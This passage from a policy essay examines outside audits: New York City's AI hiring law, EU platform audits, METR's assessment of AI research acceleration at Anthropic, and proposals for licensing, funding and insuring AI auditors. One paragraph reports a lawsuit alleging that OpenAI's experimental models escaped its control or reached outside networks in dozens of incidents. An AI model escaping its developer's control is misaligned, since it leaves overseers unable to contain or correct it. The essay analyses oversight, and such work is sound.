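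In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17, as *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports. The agency relied heavily on complaints but had received only two in two years, and three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Even a perfect hotline wouldn't help much, because applicants are supposed to learn about the AI tool from the employer's notice, and an employer that ignores the law won't post one.

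The agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Only another review could establish whether it now finds more violations. Still, the comptroller's audit of the agency has had a more visible effect than the bias audits. It found something new, and the agency had to respond in public.

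The bias audits have produced some new information, since vendors had rarely published selection rates for their tools. None of these studies shows that an employer repaired or dropped a tool because of an audit, but this may still have happened. If a vendor fixed its tool before the audit, the published figures would not show the change.

The law's effect on accountability is less clear. Its text clarified responsibility by naming the employer as the party that must get the audit. But Groves and colleagues concluded that auditors, vendors and employers were left to define the law's key terms among themselves, and did so in ways that failed to protect applicants. Employers were already liable for discrimination before 2023, however, and they still are. The likelier harm is that a hospital treats its vendor's pooled audit as a reason not to examine its own results, though nobody has measured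 how often that happens.

### Platforms that almost always fail

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, with the strictest rules for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) explains that Article 37 requires the companies that run these largest services to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether they meet their obligations. The audits cover much more than AI, but they include the algorithms that recommend posts and help remove illegal ones, and the platform's own assessment of the risks it poses to society. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, calls the audits "an important tool" of supervision.

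The platform chooses and pays the auditor, usually a large accounting firm. For each obligation, the auditor gives a positive, positive-with-comments or negative conclusion, and recommends changes wherever the conclusion isn't fully positive. The platform then has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain in writing why it won't. It must eventually publish both the audit report and its response, with confidential parts removed, a requirement HireVue didn't face when it announced its audit.

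Almost every audited platform has received a negative opinion. In the first round of audits, in 2024, Wikipedia was the only one of 19 platforms and search engines to avoid a negative conclusion, according to Compact (2026), a Dutch magazine on IT auditing. Of the 21 whose reports appeared in late 2025, 19 received a negative overall opinion. The pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments.

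These results look far harsher than the conclusions behind them. KPMG (2026), an accounting firm that performs some of these audits, compared the conclusions from both years:

| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If an auditor checks 50 obligations and each has an independent 6 per cent chance of a negative conclusion, the platform has less than a 5 per cent chance of avoiding one. Nearly every platform fails, so the overall result alone is as unhelpful as one from Primus, the food auditor that approved Jensen Farms, which passed nearly everyone. The conclusions on individual obligations are much more useful.

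Those conclusions also have limits. DSA Observatory points out that some of the benchmarks for compliance come from the platforms themselves. KPMG says the Commission's own investigations have constrained the overall conclusions. Auditors have generally been reluctant to judge a matter the regulator is already investigating. This is understandable, since the regulator may soon contradict them, but it means readers learn least from the audits about the obligations most likely to have been broken. KPMG's three percentages add up to 100, so they apparently exclude any obligation on which an auditor declined to conclude.

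### What followed the platform audits

FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter), was less reluctant and gave the company unfavourable conclusions even on obligations that the Commission was investigating. X then hired BDO for the next audit. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) treats the change as a way to avoid acting on FTI's recommendations, and questions how seriously the Commission takes the audits. Companies also change auditors for ordinary reasons, such as price, and one change proves little about X's motives. But other auditors will have noticed that X replaced the most critical firm among them.

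The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over its paid "verified" badges and its advertising records. FTI's audit could at most have added to the Commission's case, because the Commission had opened its investigation in 2023 and announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out.

A Commission official was more positive about the audits than DSA Observatory was. In November 2024 the official said that auditors had done the first round "diligently" and that many companies were already correcting themselves, as Bertuzzi (2024) reported for the news service MLex. The fall in negative conclusions from 11 to 6 per cent is consistent with such corrections. The official also said the Commission was watching for problems in the market for these audits.

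The improvement in audit results could also have less welcome explanations. Four platforms had their first audit in the second round, at least one platform changed its auditor, and the audited companies had a year to learn what paperwork auditors want. The Act's main obligations had also only recently taken effect when the first audits began, so compliance might have improved without the audits. To separate these explanations, someone would have to sample the obligations that moved from negative to positive and check what the platforms changed.

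The auditors publicly listed specific failures at individual companies, which gave supervisors new information. Platforms have probably changed some practices, though it is unclear how much of that is due to the audits. Accountability is a little clearer than before. A platform remains responsible whatever its auditor concludes, and the Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover even after a favourable audit. A platform that rejects an auditor's recommendation also has to give reasons. The main weakness is that platforms choose their auditors, so a platform that dislikes one firm's conclusions can pay another firm for a separate assessment.

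### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The deepest published examination of a frontier developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, and how much of the speedup comes from AI doing part of the research. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, progress could become too fast for regulators, or the company itself, to keep up with.

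METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR did not ask to try those models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

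Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is a single score that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that this score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

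METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also warned that progress on benchmarks may not carry over to messier work.

### What the August report left out

Anthropic's public risk report stated in August that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also read the private version, whose central estimate was just below two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an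 acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's own central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. The omission matters because two is also the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. A reader of the public report could reasonably have thought that Anthropic was some way below the threshold.

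In its separate review of the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had raised similar doubts in a May review, objecting that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. It also considered Anthropic's staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

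### Evidence that readers cannot see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the aim as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could list the kinds of evidence redacted, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but could not say what that evidence showed. It told readers they would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

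Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because if the evidence would help competitors speed up, publishing it could increase the risk that METR was assessing. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But the evidence is also commercially valuable, and outsiders can't tell how much safety or commercial interest influenced a particular redaction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the report was worth having despite the redactions, but urged Congress to get the full version, by subpoena if necessary. That would let someone other than METR examine the evidence without giving it to competitors.

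Until then, outsiders have to estimate what is missing themselves. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't on this project and hadn't seen the unredacted report, tried to estimate how much AI must be speeding up each researcher. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace might require finding algorithmic improvements two to three times as fast. If research output depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, it grows with the square root of labour, so doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas run out first.

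In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster. Staff answered with emoji reactions on an internal chat system, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

METR disclosed other limits on its work that a less scrupulous auditor could have left out. Midway through the audit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between improving its models and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the public doesn't know what it would have found. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. It can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, as METR (2026) announced in August. But it depends on developers for access, and it acknowledged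 that it might lose some by criticising redactions.

### What changed at the developers

METR gave the public a good deal of new information, though much of it was probably not new to Anthropic, which had supplied the data and had written in its private report that a factor of two was plausible. Some outsiders had also expected the result. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 in September. But an estimate from people outside the company who explain how it could be wrong is better evidence than the company's own claim.

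It is hard to tell how much METR's work influenced Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published on 5 November, and the next day Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. This timing is consistent with METR's work having hastened the announcement, but Anthropic's first warning came before METR published, securities law gave the company its own reasons to be candid with investors, and its staff had long had the underlying data. METR's presence inside the company might also have influenced the first warning.

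Anthropic has also changed its terms for outside evaluators. It could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. Under the arrangement it announced in October, it can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic attributes the wider access to its promise in September and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. METR's earlier reviews may have shown that such access was workable, but they were not the only cause of the change. OpenAI widened its internal monitoring after outside testing in 2026.

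METR's review made Anthropic more accountable in one respect. Before it, nobody outside the company could have known that its public and private reports gave such different impressions, and Anthropic now has to expect that someone will compare the next pair. Anthropic still decides what happens when its models cross a threshold, and it is clearly the responsible party, not METR. But METR can't give readers the full reasons why 80 per cent of the acceleration is attributed to AI, and Anthropic could but has chosen not to.

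## Proposals for keeping developers and auditors answerable

METR could study Anthropic for eleven weeks because Anthropic agreed to it. Most reform proposals would replace this voluntary cooperation with legal duties on developers, auditors or both. Each addresses a particular way audits have failed, and some conflict with one another.

### Reports that name their readers

A hospital can't tell from the word "audited" whether the auditor expects it to rely on the report. To fix this, the first page could name the groups who may rely on the report, the decisions they may use it for, the version tested and the date the findings lapse. Under section 552, listed hospitals would have much better grounds for suing a careless auditor.

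The statement should also describe the software around the model. OpenAI stressed in a May playbook that what a model can do depends on the tools, memory and budget it has, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. A hospital may therefore learn little about the product it buys from a good result for the model alone.

The main objection is that auditors who must name their readers will name as few as possible, as British accountants do. For compulsory audits, a legislature could set a minimum list of readers that includes customers. It could also make developers print the auditor's statement of who its readers are wherever they advertise the audit. HireVue would have had to add one paragraph. Neither rule would help the nurse, who needs the hospital and the developer to remain liable to her.

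### Taking the choice away from the developer

Under pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund, and a regulator or other outside body assigns auditors and pays them from the fund. A developer could not replace an auditor it disliked, and the auditor would have no client to please. The cost is modest, since a $2 million audit would take about 0.4 per cent of the revenue of a company just above the Illinois threshold.

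Anthropic supports part of this idea. In its June 2026 policy framework, quoted at length by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), it asks governments to fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding. But developers would engage their own evaluators, so a developer could apparently still choose a friendly one.

Assigning auditors to developers also has problems. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities. Opponents argued that agencies sure of getting work would have less reason to do it well, and Congress ordered a study instead. Gujarat's reformers addressed that problem by paying auditors for accuracy. In frontier AI, a board may also have too few auditors to choose from. If only three firms can do the work, random assignment still gives a developer a one-in-three chance of getting the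 firm it prefers.

### Licences that auditors can lose

Unlike accountants, AI auditors have had no licence that they could lose for bad work. California's AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed together with SB 813, will change that for some auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

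Registered auditors may not take on an audit if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not retaliate against whistleblowing employees. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired afterward therefore still has a reason to be lenient. Licensed accountants can be exempt from some of the rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

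The registry may also miss many audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a covered audit is an assessment of controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. An audit that a company buys for marketing may fall outside that definition. When the Assembly committee reviewed the subject in July 2026, California had never enacted a requirement to have an AI system audited.

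The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations opposed AB 1405. In a letter quoted by the committee, they called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. They wanted auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence, which is more than AB 1405 provides. One response is to establish the profession before requiring audits. A 2025 version of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, would have delayed its audit requirement until 2030 for this reason, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But auditors can hardly develop good standards without doing audits. Anthropic argued similarly in 2024 that the way to learn what works is to build a prototype and collect evidence.

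The Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would license auditors nationally. As the Assembly committee describes it, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, receive their findings, and suspend or revoke the licences of violators. Large developers would have to engage a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records. The IVO would judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, whereas the Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed it. According to *The Auditor*, a post on the blog thesythesis.ai, the penalty for developers that don't comply would be $1 million a day, which after four days would exceed the highest Illinois fine for a repeat violation.

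Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced the draft's core in July as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

A federal law could also take rights away from victims. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's June blueprint would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt, or override, state law. The visitor injured by the hospital cart would sue under state negligence law, and she could still do so if Congress preempted only state AI safety statutes. If Congress preempted negligence claims too, she would lose her claim, as the patient with the burst catheter did in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, even though no 1,200-hour government review had taken place.

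An audit oversight board would look for auditors' undiscovered mistakes, while licensing bodies mostly punish auditors whose mistakes have already come to light. Congress created such a board for accountants in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, and its inspectors examine the files of selected audits. An AI board could also repeat some of an auditor's tests on a stored copy of the model. So far, American legislators have shown more interest in guidance than in inspection. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that a proposed AI civil rights law would have required audits without addressing oversight of the auditors, while the VET AI Act would have NIST write recommendations for evaluators.

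Developers would object that a board adds more people who could leak their secrets. The board would also need files to inspect, but Illinois lets developers forbid auditors from taking notes. A state that created a board could not sensibly keep that rule.

### Private verifiers or government examiners

People who agree that AI needs outside checks disagree about who should run them. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, favours independent verification organisations (IVOs). In its model, a government sets goals and licenses these private bodies, which compete for clients and develop technical tests of whether the goals are met. Developers choose whether to take part. Fathom's opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues that the public now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to reveal.

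The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had earlier developed a stricter version called "regulatory markets", in which companies must buy oversight from a licensed private regulator and the government judges those regulators by their results. Because oversight is compulsory, the least careful developers can't opt out. But private regulators may compete for clients by being lenient, and the government can discipline them by results only where harms happen often enough to measure.

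The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is more wary. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system could overlook the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's hiring law as too narrow in scope to change what employers do. The nurse's audit fits CDT's warning about neglected harms. The original SB 813 would have fit the warning about protecting companies, because it gave certified systems near-immunity.

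ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, proposes that federal officials set binding standards for each developer's safety framework and that government examiners check whether developers meet them. Accredited private verifiers would help only once their market was strong enough to resist capture by the companies they check. Using government examiners avoids the payment problem, and the government also carried out California's successful workplace inspections. But an agency would have to recruit people whom AI companies can pay far more. Examiners can also grow close to an industry, or answer to politicians who don't want them to find anything.

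In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed, as it can with aircraft. Audits would then matter much more than they do in Illinois, where a developer can release a model whatever the auditor thinks of it. A mistaken pass would also be more dangerous, because people would take the release as proof of safety.

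Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend a more gradual approach in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment. Under SB 53, developers design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and the government checks their claims. They argue that rules written too early may entrench bad policies, while waiting leaves people exposed, so the state should collect evidence in the meantime. They accept that California must strengthen its system of outside assessment. This approach would be weak on its own if the government had nobody able to check developers' claims.

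### Duties to publish and report

An auditor that finds a danger may be able to tell only the developer. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to publish a review covering the developer's reasoning, its redactions and any disagreement about the level of risk. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish their concerns, including any about how the developer had treated them. The Great American AI Act draft would send findings to the federal centre, which could refer them to the attorney general.

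California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over experimental models that had escaped its control. He said OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which models escaped its control or reached outside networks, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). An auditor with a duty to report serious incidents might have revealed some of these sooner, if it had known about them.

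Developers may hide more from an auditor who must report what it finds. Giving auditors a right to unredacted records reduces that problem, but staff can still avoid writing things down. Publishing findings can also help attackers. American securities law offers a compromise. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and the company's board fails to deal with it, the auditor reports to the board, which has one business day to inform the regulator, and if the board doesn't, the auditor must. A similar rule for AI could give developers a short time to fix a dangerous fault before the regulator heard of it, and longer before the public did.

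### Auditors who stay

An annual audit can be out of date within weeks. The Assure Act, which Californian lawmakers introduced on 7 December 2026, would place outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials halt the training of a model in an emergency (AIAIAI.FYI, *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms*, 2026). It would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

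The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes an unnamed measure that is probably the one from Senator Jerry McNerney, the author of SB 813. It would require continuous oversight by outside evaluators established under an earlier bill. A separate bill from Senator Josh Becker would have independent evaluators verify monthly reports on how leading developers divide their computing power between safety and new capabilities. Becker said his bill would cover the five fastest-moving companies and that the cost of the evaluation was still undecided.

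Auditors who work beside a developer's staff every day can notice a risky change before it causes harm, but they can also come to see things as the staff do. To prevent this, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves the inspectors it stations at power plants to other sites after some years, but AI has few auditors to rotate. Resident auditors may also start giving advice. An auditor who suggests a fix and later reviews it is checking their own work, and the developer can blame the auditor if the fix fails. The law should therefore forbid auditors from designing safeguards, and should leave decisions about stopping a training run to the state.

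### Insurance and capped liability

PIP and the auditor of Jensen Farms both had far too little insurance to compensate the victims. Compulsory insurance would fix this if the minimum were high enough, but it could also make auditors less careful. In the earlier example of the carts, the audit firm could save 5 by skipping its check, at a 10 per cent risk of a penalty of 60. Because the firm had only 40 in assets, its expected loss was 4, less than the 5 it would save. If an insurer covers the whole penalty for a flat premium, the firm loses nothing by skipping the check.

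The insurer could restore the incentive by basing the premium on whether the auditor does the check. A fair premium would be 6 for an auditor that skips the check and nothing for one that does it, so the auditor would rather spend 5 on the check. But to know which premium to charge, the insurer would have to inspect the auditor's work, much as an oversight board would.

A cap on liability deals with the opposite danger, that a single claim could ruin a careful auditor. Suppose an audit earns a fee of $500,000, careful work costs $300,000 more than careless work, and victims lose $20 million. A careful auditor has a 5 per cent chance of having to pay, and a careless one has a 45 per cent chance.

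| Most the auditor can owe | Average bill if careful | Average bill if careless | Saved by being careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million (no cap) | $1 million | $9 million | $8 million |
| $2 million | $100,000 | $900,000 | $800,000 |
| $500,000 (the fee) | $25,000 | $225,000 | $200,000 |

Without a cap, even a careful auditor expects to pay twice its fee, so it turns the work down. With a cap equal to the fee, carelessness is profitable, because a careless auditor saves $300,000 and pays only $200,000. The middle cap avoids both problems. Germany already caps the liability of listed companies' auditors for ordinary negligence at €16 million. But the middle cap leaves victims $18 million short, so it is fair to them only if the developer stays liable for the whole loss and carries enough insurance to pay it.

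### Whether anyone would take the job

The most practical objection to heavier liability is that it would drive away the few people able to audit frontier AI. According to thesythesis.ai, anyone competent to examine a leading developer either came from one or could work at one. By the time the Carnegie report came out, one of its writers had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. Auditors can also refuse to accept the liability, as the rating agencies did in 2010. METR takes no payment for its reviews, so it would have little reason to accept a risk that could use up its donations.

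Liability might also drive away the wrong firms, because a large, careful firm has more to lose from a mistaken verdict than a small one that could declare bankruptcy and start again under another name. Compulsory insurance would make it harder to escape liability this way, but a new non-profit might be unable to buy it, since insurers have almost no record of claims to base a price on.

Supporters of liability can reply that auditors mostly fear being blamed for accidents they could not have prevented. A legislature could instead penalise them for specific failures, such as skipping an agreed test, certifying something they never checked or hiding a conflict of interest. A careful auditor can avoid these even if experts disagree about what a good audit involves. Public money could help new auditors get started, as Anthropic proposes. If competent auditors are still too scarce, a legislature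 can limit compulsory audits to a few developers at first, which would be safer than letting many developers advertise audits that nobody would take responsibility for.
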